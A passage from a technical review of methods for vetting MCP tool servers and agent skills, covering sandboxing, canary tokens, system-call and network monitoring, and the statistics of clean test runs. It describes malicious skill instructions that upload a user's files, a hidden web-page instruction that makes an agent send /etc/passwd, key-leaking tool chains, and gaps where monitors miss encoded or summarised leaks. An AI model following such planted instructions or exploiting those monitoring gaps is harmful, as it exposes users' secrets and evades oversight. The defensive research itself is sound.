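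A basic description can be enough to assign a broad label. "Convert a webpage to markdown" clearly implies network access, though it doesn't limit which addresses the tool can reach. Such limits are more likely to appear in parameter descriptions, where 77% of tools had operating constraints. But security information was even rarer there than in the main descriptions, at under 2%, and about 10% of tools had no parameter descriptions.

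Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, found similar weaknesses in a much larger set of 10,831 servers. Of these, 3,093 lacked descriptions of what a tool returns, which is the text that enters the model's context. They also found 3,449 servers that gave parameters the wrong meaning, so some declarations are inaccurate as well as incomplete.

The same study suggests that tool authors have a strong incentive to write descriptions for the model that selects tools. When several servers did the same job, the one whose description met the researchers' quality standard was chosen 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. The standard rewards accuracy and completeness, so competition could improve descriptions for reviewers too. However, an author can make a tool's purpose clear to a model without mentioning which files or hosts the tool can reach.

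Security wording also needs careful reading, because it may be an instruction to the model. Shi and colleagues built SpellSmith, which adds safety guidance to tool descriptions and has the model review its intended calls. In a test with 792 malicious prompts, attacks succeeded only 0.13% of the time. This defence influences how the model uses a tool but doesn't change the tool's code. If a description warns against fetching private addresses, a profile should record the warning as declared guidance, since the tool may still fetch such an address if called with one.

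## Running a tool under control

A reviewer can test whether a tool will fetch a private address by calling it with one. On an ordinary machine, however, that call would give unfamiliar code the access being reviewed. Controlled execution means running the tool in an isolated environment, with planted data and limited access, and recording what it does.

Isolating the diagnostic tool that returned a developer's API token keeps it away from real credentials, but it then has no token to return, so the run shows little. The reviewer therefore plants a canary, in this case a fake token with a unique value. If that value appears in the tool's output, the reviewer can tell where the data came from. Access limits also produce evidence when they block an attempt. The run also needs limits on time and the number of calls, because a server normally keeps running until its client stops it, and some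 calls never return.

### Isolating the tool

WebAssembly gives the reviewer the most exact control over access. Programs in this format reach files, environment variables and the network through an interface called WASI. They have no access by default, according to WASI's *Security* page. SandScope's WASI path grants selected environment variables and one data folder, caps the size of the captured output, and blocks or mediates network use by default. The reviewer writes the granted set G as a short list, which a colleague can reuse to repeat the run.

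But few tools come in this form, so someone has to compile the tool to WebAssembly or write an adapter that invokes it. In the 30-program benchmark that Tan and colleagues built for SandScope, 12 programs ran directly as WebAssembly, 3 needed an adapter, and 15 ran only as ordinary programs. For real repositories, SandScope mostly uses a second, native path, which starts an unmodified server with its usual command.

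The native path does not confine the server, so Tan and colleagues advise pairing it with a container or an operating-system sandbox when the server is untrusted. Without either, the server's code runs with the user's own access, even if the user planted canaries first.

An operating-system sandbox runs a tool's code unchanged but blocks certain file and network requests. Seatbelt does this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes how the coding agent Claude Code uses these two systems for shell commands. Commands can write only to the working folder, and they need approval for each new network domain. By default they can still read most of the computer, including login keys in `~/.ssh`, and they inherit the environment variables of the program that started them. These defaults are convenient for a developer's own build commands but far too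 permissive for vetting a third-party tool.

Claude Code's shell sandbox does not cover MCP servers. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, they run unconstrained on the host unless the user isolates the whole application. A separate package, the sandbox runtime, can wrap a single server. If the runtime's default settings file is missing, it still starts, but it blocks network access and allows writes only to a few built-in folders, so starting without an error does not prove that the reviewer's own rules are in force.

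Containers give a program its own view of the file system, so the user's home folder is absent unless someone mounts it. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, ran ten real MCP servers in a container that they could reset or rebuild after a harmful request. They had to remap the paths to programs, settings and workspaces so the servers could find their files inside the container. An interceptor in the container logged the servers' requests to outside services.

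Recording a tool's behavior in detail can weaken the container it runs in. The scanner in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* uses a Linux feature called eBPF to log system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The scanner requires privileged containers, and Docker says that privileged mode "dramatically weakens the isolation". A container also needs this mode if it has to start other containers. A virtual machine separates the tool from the host more strongly because it has its own operating-system kernel, but it takes more effort to set up.

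None of these methods can contain a remote server, so the reviewer can only send it calls and examine the replies. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 MCP endpoints were publicly accessible by May 2026, so this limitation affects many tools.

Restrictions can also break the behaviour that a reviewer wants to study. Inside Claude Code's sandbox, for example, `docker` commands fail, and some Go programs cannot verify secure connections on macOS. Huang and colleagues guard against this by running each candidate three times. They first make the harmful call without the sandbox, to see whether the tool returns the contents of a planted credential file. They then make an ordinary call inside the sandbox, which must succeed. Finally, they repeat the harmful call inside the sandbox, which must not return the planted contents. If the ordinary call succeeds, a failed attack is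 unlikely to mean that the sandbox broke the tool. Because the first call runs without the sandbox, its safety depends on the test machine and the fake credentials.

### One run from start to finish

SandScope plants canaries by giving selected environment variables unique values, putting marked files in a data folder, and generating separate values for the arguments it will send. The separate argument values make it possible to distinguish a tool that repeats its input from one that returns an environment canary, which exposes data the caller never supplied.

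The location of a planted file also affects what can be learned from it. Huang and colleagues place a fake credential file outside every folder that the tool has reason to read, and a harmless marker file inside its workspace. For the Git server's `git_add` tool, the credential file must be outside both the repository and the tool's software libraries, because the tool has to read both and a file in either would fall within its permitted scope.

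With the canaries in place, SandScope starts the server, completes the opening exchange and requests the tool list. In its deeper, targeted pass, it ranks the tools by their names, descriptions and schemas. It gives priority to tools that seem to report configuration, status or debugging information, or that list and read files. It skips tools whose names or descriptions contain words that suggest side effects, such as "delete", "write", "create", "install", "execute" or "deploy".

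This filter makes the run safer but leaves out many of the tools that would worry a reviewer most. SandScope would skip `write_file`, so nobody would see the usage metrics it sends. It would also skip most shell tools. Some leaks, like the one through `git_add`, also depend on an earlier change. And since the filter relies on the tool author's wording, a tool that deletes files under the name `tidy_workspace` might pass.

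A reviewer who can reset the environment needs the filter less. Huang and colleagues called a writing tool on a server named mcp-architect, which added a caller-supplied project ID to its storage path without checking it. The call wrote a marker file outside the storage folder when run without a sandbox, but the operating system blocked the write when a sandbox was in place. A reset does not restore outside services, so a tool that deletes cloud resources should still run only against a disposable account.

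SandScope next builds arguments from the schema. Suppose a tool called `read_log` returns the lines of a log file that contain a search term, and its schema requires six arguments. SandScope's rules would fill them roughly as follows.

| Argument | Type in the schema | Rule | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `log_path` | String naming a file | Use the path of a planted file | `/audit/data/canary.txt` |
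| `search_term` | String | Use an argument canary | `MCP_INPUT_CANARY_4821` |
| `max_lines` | Integer | Use a small constant | `1` |
| `summary_only` | True or false | Use true | `true` |
| `format` | Either `text` or `json` | Use the first option | `text` |
| `window` | Object with a required integer, `start_line` | Fill the required fields by the same rules | `{"start_line": 1}` |

The call is valid, and the tool will open the planted file, but it will probably not return the file's contents. The search term does not occur in the file, and `summary_only` makes the tool return a count instead of the matching lines. A person would try the call again with a common word and `summary_only` set to false. The rules make the run easy to repeat, but they test only one combination of settings, and a generated string often makes a poor search term, city name or account number. In one of SandScope's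 real cases, a code-repository tool failed to look up a generated identifier because the identifier was invalid or inaccessible.

SandScope sends the call and saves the full exchange of messages, along with the program's other output, its exit status and the time it took. If a call fails, SandScope records the failure and moves on to the next tool, continuing until it has used up its budget. It records the host and port of blocked connections only if the operator has enabled a network monitor or policy. Otherwise, its only network evidence is requests that appear in the captured output. It then searches for the canaries in the text that a model would read.

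### Other ways to choose inputs

Fuzzing means sending a program many unusual or hostile inputs to see how it reacts. The fuzzer in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* puts attack strings, such as shell commands or paths that lead outside a folder, into tool arguments while eBPF records the system calls. It can trigger bugs that ordinary inputs never do, and it works without analyzing the source code.

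The published test of this fuzzer is hard to interpret. The dynamic scan flagged all nine deliberately vulnerable servers, but five of them received the same risk score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from malicious tools to outdated packages. The scan may have mostly detected what these five JavaScript servers had in common, such as startup activity, and the test included no harmless server to rule this out. The static analyser scored the same five at 0 because it cannot parse JavaScript, so the difference between the two scores is weak evidence of hidden behaviour.

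Another approach is to give an agent a task and let it choose the calls. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write requests for random combinations of two to five servers. The requests were expected to need 5.67 tools on average. Such tasks exercise sequences of calls that a tool-by-tool scan would miss, but they are less dependable for testing a particular tool, because the agent may not call it.

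Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, encountered this problem with bytebot, an open-source agent that offers 16 tools with overlapping purposes. An agent could easily pick a similar tool instead of the intended one, or rewrite an argument that looked malicious. Their system therefore starts from the code, using static analysis to find places where an argument can reach a dangerous function, such as one that runs shell commands, and to identify the tool involved. A language model then writes requests intended to make an agent call that tool. Instrumentation in the server records whether the dangerous function was reached, and the system revises either the wording that selects the tool or the argument itself. Sun and colleagues used this method on 39,884 open-source repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

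Huang and colleagues also aim at a weakness found in the code, but they call the tool directly. They always target the planted credential file and have a language model vary only the form of the argument. A bare path was enough in 144 of their 150 confirmed cases. In the other six, they had to embed the path in a valid file of the kind the tool expected, such as a Word document, because the tool would have rejected a bare path before opening anything. SandScope's simple string rules would probably miss those six.

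Aimed inputs are best for confirming a particular suspicion, but they are poorly suited to a broad survey. They require source code and a known type of flaw. Sun and colleagues also deliberately exclude tools designed to perform privileged operations, but a capability profile must cover them. A reviewer could reasonably start with schema-guided calls to as many tools as is safely possible, then aim further inputs at any tool whose code or declarations point to shell access or credentials.

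### Running a skill with an agent

A skill cannot be tested by calling it with arguments, because part of its program is prose. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for making PowerPoint presentations. Its instructions tell the agent to finish any edit by running a backup script on the presentation. The script uploads the file to a fixed outside server. The instruction looks routine on its own, and the script prints only a usage message when run without a filename. The upload happens when an agent follows the instruction and supplies the user's presentation.

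Pandey and colleagues therefore used one model to run the skills and, for most of them, another to assess the results. The executing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, ran each skill in an isolated sandbox that recorded processes, tool calls and outbound network traffic. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then judged the records for 5,769 of the 6,309 listings. A Claude model judged five more, and the rest have no recorded judge. Claude models had also done the static analysis, so using a judge from another company reduced the chance that both assessments would miss the same problems.

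Few of these skills had a control run to separate their actions from the agent's. *SkillSentry* (2026) includes such a control by running the same task twice from the same starting state, once with the skill and once without it.

The executing agent's judgement also affects the test. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), the agent inspects the skill, creates harmless dummy inputs if it needs them, and decides which of the permitted actions to attempt. The system keeps the agent's own account separate from the records of system calls, files and network traffic. An agent's report that it refused to send a file does not establish that the skill tried to send one. A cautious model may refuse the step that the reviewer needs to see, and a weak one may fail to carry out the instructions.

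In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested skills by giving GPT-3.5-turbo both ordinary tasks and hostile prompts. That model is far less capable than the ones that now run agents. They tested a skill this way only if both their own text analysis and an independent scanner had flagged it.

A skill may also need a realistic setting before it does anything interesting. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes a system that writes tasks for each skill and prepares the files, fake credentials and saved state the tasks need. If a run fails before it reaches the relevant part of the skill, a language model diagnoses the problem and tries again within a fixed budget. The system also supplies mock versions of outside applications, such as a Gmail command, so that the run can continue without a real account.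 However, a skill that depends on details of the real service may behave differently with the mock version.

### How often real tools run

Automated runs often stop before they exercise a tool. Of 100 popular repositories, SandScope identified 91 that it could try to run and completed a shallow scan of 35. Tan and colleagues also separated dedicated MCP servers from repositories only related to MCP, many of which contain examples, libraries or partial integrations.

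| Repositories | Attempted | Completed | Build failed | Startup failed | Call failed or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated servers | 42 | 28 (67%) | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Related repositories | 49 | 7 (14%) | 15 | 21 | 6 |
| All | 91 | 35 (38%) | 19 | 31 | 6 |

The overall figure is therefore too pessimistic for someone vetting an actual server. Huang and colleagues had similar success on a much larger scale. They tried to start 7,222 local open-source servers, and about two thirds (4,806) reached their final set, which required that a server start and its tools be discovered.

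Whether a server runs depends heavily on its programming language. In Huang and colleagues' data, 86% of Python servers and 73% of Node (JavaScript) servers started, compared with 24% of Go servers and 12% of Rust servers. SandScope completed only two of 11 Go repositories and neither of the two Rust ones. It did better with JavaScript packages than with Python, the reverse of Huang and colleagues' result, so the order of those two probably depends on the sample and the installation procedure. Either way, findings from automated runs are mostly about JavaScript and Python servers.

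A tool may fail even when its server starts, because many tools need an account with an outside service. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) examined 1,520 servers from the Smithery marketplace. An agent could connect to 627 of them without extra purchases or specific API keys. A language model then tried each tool with realistic inputs and found that 416 servers (27% of the 1,520) had at least one tool that returned real, relevant data. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) also found that most servers need private API keys or other services. It started with 5,588 server configurations and kept only 70 servers for a test set that anyone could run.

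A canary API token is fake, so it cannot log in. A server may reject it at startup, or every call may return the same authentication error. The reviewer can instead create a disposable account with a real token that has almost no permissions, and use canaries for everything else. Zhang and colleagues' container could automatically restart servers and could restore its own state, but some of the tools still needed real cloud services and data.

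Pandey and colleagues executed all but three of their skills, a much higher completion rate than for servers, but the two rates measure different things. A server that lacks a dependency fails to start, while an agent given a broken skill can still read the instructions, create a file and finish its session.

Computing time is a minor obstacle. SandScope's 35 successful scans took a median of 3.2 seconds, and 95% finished within 24.2 seconds. Building and starting the server accounted for most of the longer times. A reviewer considering only one tool can fix the installation by hand, open a test account and choose arguments that make sense for the tool, which an automated scan of 100 repositories cannot do.

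## What a run shows about files, environment and network

The Open Source Security Foundation's *Package Analysis* project already profiles the behaviour of ordinary software packages by looking at which files a package accesses, which addresses it connects to and which commands it runs. For an agent's tool, a reviewer also needs to know what text the tool returns, because the model will read it. No single monitor records file access, connections, commands and returned text together.

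### Where a reviewer can observe a tool

The easiest record to make is the protocol transcript, which contains every message between the test client and the server. It includes all arguments and results, so it shows the exact text a model would have received, but not how the tool produced that text. If a tool replies "done", the transcript is the same whether the tool read a password file or did nothing.

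The transcript can also be ambiguous when a sandbox blocks something. Huang and colleagues found that some servers pass on the operating system's permission error, while others return an empty or harmless reply. An empty or harmless reply doesn't show whether the operating system refused a request, or which one.

A tool call shows that an action was requested, but not that the server carried it out. Nyuway's open-source sandbox for MCP servers has a rule for sensitive file reads that fires when a tool's name or arguments mention a location such as `/etc/passwd` or the folder of login keys. The sandbox's rule for destructive tools also relies on names, so a call to `git_commit` triggers it. Both rules pick out calls worth checking, but neither establishes that the server opened or changed a file.

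System calls are better evidence of what a tool did than the tool's own reports. A program must make a system call to open a file, start another program or make a connection, and a monitor can log these calls independently of the tool. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran skills in containers with system-call tracing, network capture, file auditing and fake credentials.

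A trace's contents depend on where the monitor attaches. The monitor in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) checks each file operation as it returns and counts a read or write only if it transferred some bytes, which keeps failed operations out of the list of completed ones. For vetting a tool, the trace should log both the request and its outcome, because blocked attempts also belong in the observed set.

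A system-call trace omits anything a program does purely in its own memory and doesn't show why the program took an action. As Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight*, a system monitor cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one.

File-change monitors are simpler to set up but record less. The Linux manual's *inotify(7)* page lists the limits of the standard Linux interface for them. Events don't identify the process that caused them. The interface misses access through memory mapping, in which a program treats a file as part of its own memory, and it covers subfolders only if the monitor adds each one. If events arrive too fast, the system drops some. Nyuway's monitor logs only writes and deletions, so a server could read a credentials file without producing any file event.

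A reviewer can also compare the test folders before and after a call. This catches lasting changes but misses files that the tool creates and then deletes. Huang and colleagues needed evidence from the file system for the mcp-architect server because it wrote outside its storage folder without returning any file contents.

Network monitors differ mainly in how much of a connection they record. Nyuway logs DNS lookups, which find the numerical address for a host name. A tool that already has the address makes no lookup, and a lookup doesn't prove that a connection followed. A firewall log records the host and port of each attempted connection. The interceptor that Zhang and colleagues placed in their container records whole web requests, including the authorisation steps and parameters.

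Encryption hides the content of most web traffic from a monitor on the network. AgentSight captures this content by attaching to the functions in common encryption libraries that handle text before encryption and after decryption. *AgentLoupe*, a later monitor by Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), does the same, capturing up to roughly 128 KiB per record. Both were built to watch agents, but the method would also work on a tool server that uses one of these libraries.

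Blocking the network protects the reviewer, but the log then contains the destination of each refused connection without the data the tool would have sent. To find out what `write_file` puts in its usage metrics, for example, a reviewer would have to let it connect to a stand-in server that accepts the message.

### Evidence for each kind of access

Some evidence shows that an access took place, while other evidence only suggests it.

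| Access | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | A logged successful read, or planted contents in the output | The file's path in an argument or error message |
| Changing a file | A logged write by the tool's process, or a difference between the folder before and after | A reply that claims the file was saved |
| Reading an environment variable | A canary value in the output, or a log from inside the program | The variable's name in the output |
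| Contacting a host | A logged connection attempt | A web address in the output, or a DNS lookup alone |

Environment variables are harder to monitor than files or network activity. A process receives its full list of variables when it starts. According to the Linux manual's *getenv(3)* page, the usual function for reading one searches that list and returns a pointer to the value. This requires no system call, so an ordinary lookup doesn't appear in a system-call trace.

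A monitor therefore has to work inside the program. Nyuway's sandbox does this by adding a small piece of code to Python's startup, so the monitor doesn't cover servers written in other languages. In version 1.0, it is also off outside the container, where Python servers normally run. In practice, it covers only Python servers that run in a container image the reviewer supplies.

Even a complete log of environment variable lookups would be of little use, because ordinary programs read variables for the home folder, the language and much else. It is more useful to know where a secret value goes. Planting a canary, a fake secret that is easy to recognize, directly tests whether the value reaches one important destination, the text returned to the model.

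When no network monitor is running, SandScope relies only on "network intent", meaning signs of an outbound request in the captured output. This is much weaker evidence than a logged connection, because a tool can print a web address without contacting it, or make a request that doesn't show up in the output.

### From a canary to a witness

A witness is a recorded match showing that bytes from a known source reached a sink, here the text that a model will read. SandScope finds witnesses essentially by searching text. Suppose it starts the server for the diagnostic tool that prints its own settings, with the variable `API_TOKEN` set to `MCP_ENV_CANARY_7306`, and then calls the tool. The reply contains the line `mode=debug; API_TOKEN=MCP_ENV_CANARY_7306`.

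SandScope first extracts the text that an agent would probably pass to its model. It looks for output lines containing a marker such as `PROMPT:`, and for fields named `prompt` or `messages` in structured data. If a structured reply has neither field, SandScope collects the reply's text values and records where each one appeared. It skips very short values and fields that look like a status or an identifier. Here it extracts the settings line from the first text block of the result.

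Next it cuts each source value into snippets: the whole value where practical, a stretch from the beginning, a stretch from the end and, for long values, sometimes one from the middle. Tan and colleagues include the endings because logs and error messages often show only the last part of a key.

SandScope then searches the extracted text for each snippet. It searches the text as it stands, again with separators removed, and again after decoding anything that looks like base64, hexadecimal or ROT13. The first two are common ways to write data as plain characters, and ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. In the example, the plain search succeeds at once, and SandScope records a witness like this one, together with a confidence label:

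| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Source | Environment variable `API_TOKEN` |
| Sink | First text block in the result of the diagnostic tool |
| Matched snippet | `MCP_ENV_CANARY_7306` |
| Matching method | Exact substring |

Another reviewer can check this record against the saved transcript without trusting SandScope's judgement. If the tool had instead returned the canary in base64, as `TUNQX0VOVl9DQU5BUllfNzMwNg==`, a plain search would have missed it, but SandScope would have decoded the string and recorded the match with a different method.

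Partial matches need more care. If several canaries begin with `MCP_ENV_CANARY_`, a match on that prefix alone points to the environment but not to a particular variable. A reviewer can avoid this by putting the unique digits first. Short snippets are also more likely to match ordinary text by accident.

Tan and colleagues tested the detector on seven ways of returning a secret. Plain searching caught the whole value, a combination of its beginning and end, and its end alone. The full detector also caught the ROT13, hexadecimal and base64 versions and one broken up by separators. Since the detector has a matching step for each of these, the test confirms that the steps work. It doesn't measure how often real tools return secrets in these forms.

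### Results on test programs and real servers

The main controlled test used 30 small programs in Go, Python, Rust and TypeScript. Some leaked environment variables or files, some repeated content from elsewhere, some imitated malware contacting its operator, and others were harmless. Tan and colleagues labelled each program beforehand with the finding they expected: a flow of data to the model, a sign of network intent, both, or neither.

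SandScope produced the expected finding for 16 of the 18 programs that should have had one, a recall of 0.889, and raised no false alarms on the 12 harmless programs. Both misses, one in Go and one in Rust, were programs that imitated malware calling home. Their output contained no sign of this that SandScope could use, so the misses reflect the weakness of relying on output to detect network activity.

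Twelve harmless programs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 22%, a test of this size would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. The researchers also wrote both the detector and the definition of a correct finding, so the test is best read as a check that the system works as designed.

The test on real servers began with the 35 repositories that had completed a shallow scan. SandScope successfully re-ran 33 of them with arguments built from each tool's schema and recorded 60 witnesses in 12 repositories.

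| Repositories | Re-run | With at least one witness | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated MCP servers | 26 | 9 | 55 |
| Related repositories | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| All | 33 | 12 (36%) | 60 |

Canaries appear in the output of real, popular tools, even when a scanner makes only cautious calls. The figure of 60 is harder to interpret because Tan and colleagues do not break it down by source. A witness can come from a planted secret or from an argument that the tool merely repeated, and the consequences are very different.

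### Why a witness is not a vulnerability

Tan and colleagues describe three of the real repositories without naming them. In Repo A, SandScope called a tool for inspecting the environment, and the result contained the planted environment canary unchanged, which shows that the tool returned a value from its own process to the model. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the tool is for. A developer debugging a test machine may want this output, but a company that keeps production keys in the same environment would not.

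Repo B is the code-repository tool that could not look up a made-up identifier. Its error text repeated that identifier, which was an argument canary. This is a genuine witness, but the tool disclosed nothing new because the caller had supplied the value. An error message that names the missing repository is normally good design.

Repo C would rank last among these repositories by number of witnesses because it has none, but its behaviour may deserve more attention. SandScope called a desktop configuration tool that had not been given a network label based on its metadata, and the monitor recorded blocked connections to an outside host that supports a web browser. The repository also returned local configuration or diagnostic text, which SandScope could not trace to a source because none of it matched a planted value.

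Huang and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an argument *a* and a file *f* form a "disclosure witness" only if calling the tool with *a* reads *f*, the read falls outside the scope *B* that the tool's contract and deployment justify, and the contents of *f* appear word for word in the reply. A SandScope witness from a planted file shows only where the contents ended up, so the reviewer still has to decide whether the read fell outside *B*.

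Whether a file access is legitimate can depend on earlier calls. The `git_init` tool in Anthropic's Git server would turn any writable folder into a repository, including `~/.ssh`, where login keys are kept. Later calls could then name that folder as their repository and return the private keys. Those reads look legitimate if they are checked only against the new repository, because they stay inside it. The violation was the first call, which acted outside the workspace, although its reply need not contain any secret. Anthropic has since removed `git_init` from the server.

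Some vulnerabilities also produce no witness. Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 cases, and in 136 of them the reply contained the planted secret. They confirmed the other 14 from different evidence, such as files the tool had written or a change in the form of its reply.

Deciding whether a skill is malicious can take considerable judgement even after a run produces a warning sign. Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 skills that had looked suspicious in static analysis, and 762 triggered at least one warning sign, such as contacting an undocumented domain. Two researchers then compared the logs, code and documentation for each of these, and the team confirmed 157 skills as malicious, about one in five of those with a warning sign.

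### Attributing an action to the tool

A tool's observed set should include only actions that the tool caused. The log may also contain actions by an installer, the language runtime or the agent. For instance, if a server's launch command first downloads packages, a network monitor will record connections that the server's own code didn't make.

The usual starting point is the process tree, which is the server's process and all its descendants. AgentSight builds such a tree for a whole agent. It also checks whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and whether the two share text such as a file name or command. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to send `/etc/passwd` to a collection server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37 and connected the page to the theft.

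Process trees miss effects that pass through a file to an unrelated program. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a compromised agent writes a script and schedules it to run every hour. The system's scheduler, which the agent didn't start, later runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. AgentLoupe labels a file when the agent writes it and passes the label to any process that opens or executes the file. This let the researchers trace the connection back to the original exchange with the model.

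Labels of this kind are weaker evidence than a witness. A process that opens a labelled file receives the label even if it ignores the contents. Agent-Warden also passes a label from a finished child process to its parent, and Cui and colleagues state that this doesn't imply that any data was transferred. Bao and colleagues tested only two attack cases and have not measured how often their labels spread too far or fail to follow the data. The labels are useful for finding a chain of events that someone can then check.

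The process tree helps less with skills because the agent itself runs the commands. In all of Pandey and colleagues' control runs, the agent used the shell and read environment variables, so their logs cannot show whether a skill caused either action.

Most listings ran once without a control, so the researchers tried to remove the agent's routine activity statistically. They dropped four runtimes by name, along with any process or tool name that appeared for at least half of all listings. This left 522 process names. But the filter keeps anything the sandbox logged for fewer than half the listings, whatever caused it. Shell use and environment reads remained in the results, at 518 listings each, despite what the controls had shown.

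Those equal counts are a reason for extra caution. The researchers used a second static-analysis model for part of their collection, and that part also contained exactly 518 listings. They don't explain the match, but the sandbox may have logged shell and environment events for only one batch. If so, the figure of one skill in twelve using the shell mostly reflects how the researchers collected the data. The counts for credential reads (344 listings) and outbound requests (286) may be more informative, since Pandey and colleagues don't report that these appeared in every control. However, these counts also come mostly from single runs.

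A reviewer checking a single skill can do better with paired runs like SkillSentry's, preferably several pairs, because an agent's behaviour can vary between runs. For a tool server, the simplest control is to start it, request the tool list and wait without calling any tools. Actions that appear only after a call are probably due to that call. The reviewer can also run a trivial server written in the same language to see what the language runtime does by itself.

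Startup activity belongs in the profile if it comes from the server or the libraries bundled with it, but not if it comes from the reviewer's own installer or test agent. The connections in Repo C, for example, might have come from a bundled browser library. They would still belong in the profile, because a user who installs the server gets that library too.

### Risk scores without a baseline

The evaluation in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* shows what can happen without such a control. The paper's toolkit, mcp-sec-audit, turns the kernel monitor's log of a fuzzing run into a list of capabilities, then adds them up, weighted by severity and confidence, to give a risk score out of 100.

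The researchers scanned their nine vulnerable servers first with static analysis and then in a Docker container.

| Server | Language | Static score | Score from the run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace file actions | Python | 29.0 | 48.5 | 19.5 |
| Wikipedia | Python | 15.0 | 34.2 | 19.2 |
| Malicious code execution | JavaScript | 0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Exposed secrets and personal data | JavaScript | 0 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
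| Indirect prompt injection | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| Indirect prompt injection, remote | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| Malicious tools | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| Look-alike package name | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| Outdated packages | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |

The paper reports an average increase of 36.2 points, but the differences in its table average 52.2. The static analyser cannot read JavaScript, so only the two Python servers allow a fair comparison. Their scores rose by about 19 points.

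The JavaScript servers received similar scores in the runs. A server built to execute malicious code scored only 4.6 points higher than one whose problem was outdated packages.

Scanning one harmless JavaScript server would show how much of the score comes from activity that all of these servers share. If that server also scored about 60, the vulnerabilities would account for at most a few points. If it scored close to zero, the results would be much more convincing. For a profile, the log entries behind a score are more useful than the total, because a reviewer can discard the ones that also appear in a control server's log.

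## What a run that shows nothing can prove

A logged connection proves that a tool can make one. A clean log is much weaker evidence, because a tool that didn't touch the login keys during a run may still be able to.

### The argument from absence

Written out in full, with X standing for any file, environment variable or host, the argument runs as follows:

1. The record of the test runs shows no access to X.
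2. If the tool had touched X during those runs, the record would show it.
3. If the tool can touch X at all, it would have done so during those runs.
4. The tool that the user will run is the same as the tool that the reviewer tested.
5. Therefore the tool cannot touch X.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, but the reviewer can check only the first by reading the log, and any of the other three could be false.

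Monitors can miss an access. A system-call trace, for example, omits ordinary lookups of environment variables. SandScope's canary search detects copies of a planted value and a few simple encodings of it, but Tan and colleagues list encryption, compression, hashing and summarising among the changes it would miss. A tool that reads a configuration file and returns a one-sentence summary therefore exposes some of the file's contents without the search detecting it.

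The assumption that the runs would have triggered every possible access is almost always false. A tool's arguments determine which parts of its code run, and a test tries only some arguments. In the earlier `read_log` example, SandScope's rules set `summary_only` to true, so the code that returns matching lines would never run, however often the scanner repeated the call. A tool that receives a fake token may stop at the login error, and a server that fails to start shows nothing.

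A sandbox run can miss code that nothing calls. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills whose setup scripts make lasting changes to the agent's configuration. No file in each skill refers to its setup script, so the agent in the sandbox never ran it. A user who notices the script and runs it by hand would get those changes. The automated static phase had no check for such scripts either, so the researchers discovered the family only when people read the files.

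Ordinary code may also run only at certain times or in certain environments. A tool might check for updates once a week, delete old logs when a disk is nearly full, or read a settings file only if one exists. A three-second run on a fresh test machine would probably trigger none of these.

SandScope's results show how much a run can miss. Tan and colleagues re-ran 33 repositories with deeper calls. Of these, 19 declared a capability that may involve outside communication, but only five of those produced any network evidence. The researchers treat the other 14 as cases where the run did not exercise the capability, which may have needed particular arguments, credentials or services. Some of the 14 labels could be wrong, but a reviewer who took the lack of network evidence as proof would have cleared all 14 of network use.

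Finally, the tool may change after the test. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol gives applications no built-in way to check whether a tool's implementation or behaviour has changed since the user approved it. A server may also download part of its code each time it starts, so its behaviour can change while the installed package stays the same.

### How much a clean record rules out

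A reviewer can still draw a weaker conclusion from clean runs, namely that the tool touches X rarely. Suppose it does so in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent of one another. One run is then clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* runs are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

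If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of a clean record would be less than one in twenty. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula for small trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

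For larger *n* the bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30.

| Clean runs | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | No use |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 140 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
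| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If 60 runs show no access to X, the 95% upper bound on how often the tool touches X is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9% of runs. The tool could therefore still touch X about once in every twenty runs. At that rate, an agent that called it 100 times a week would trigger the access about five times a week.

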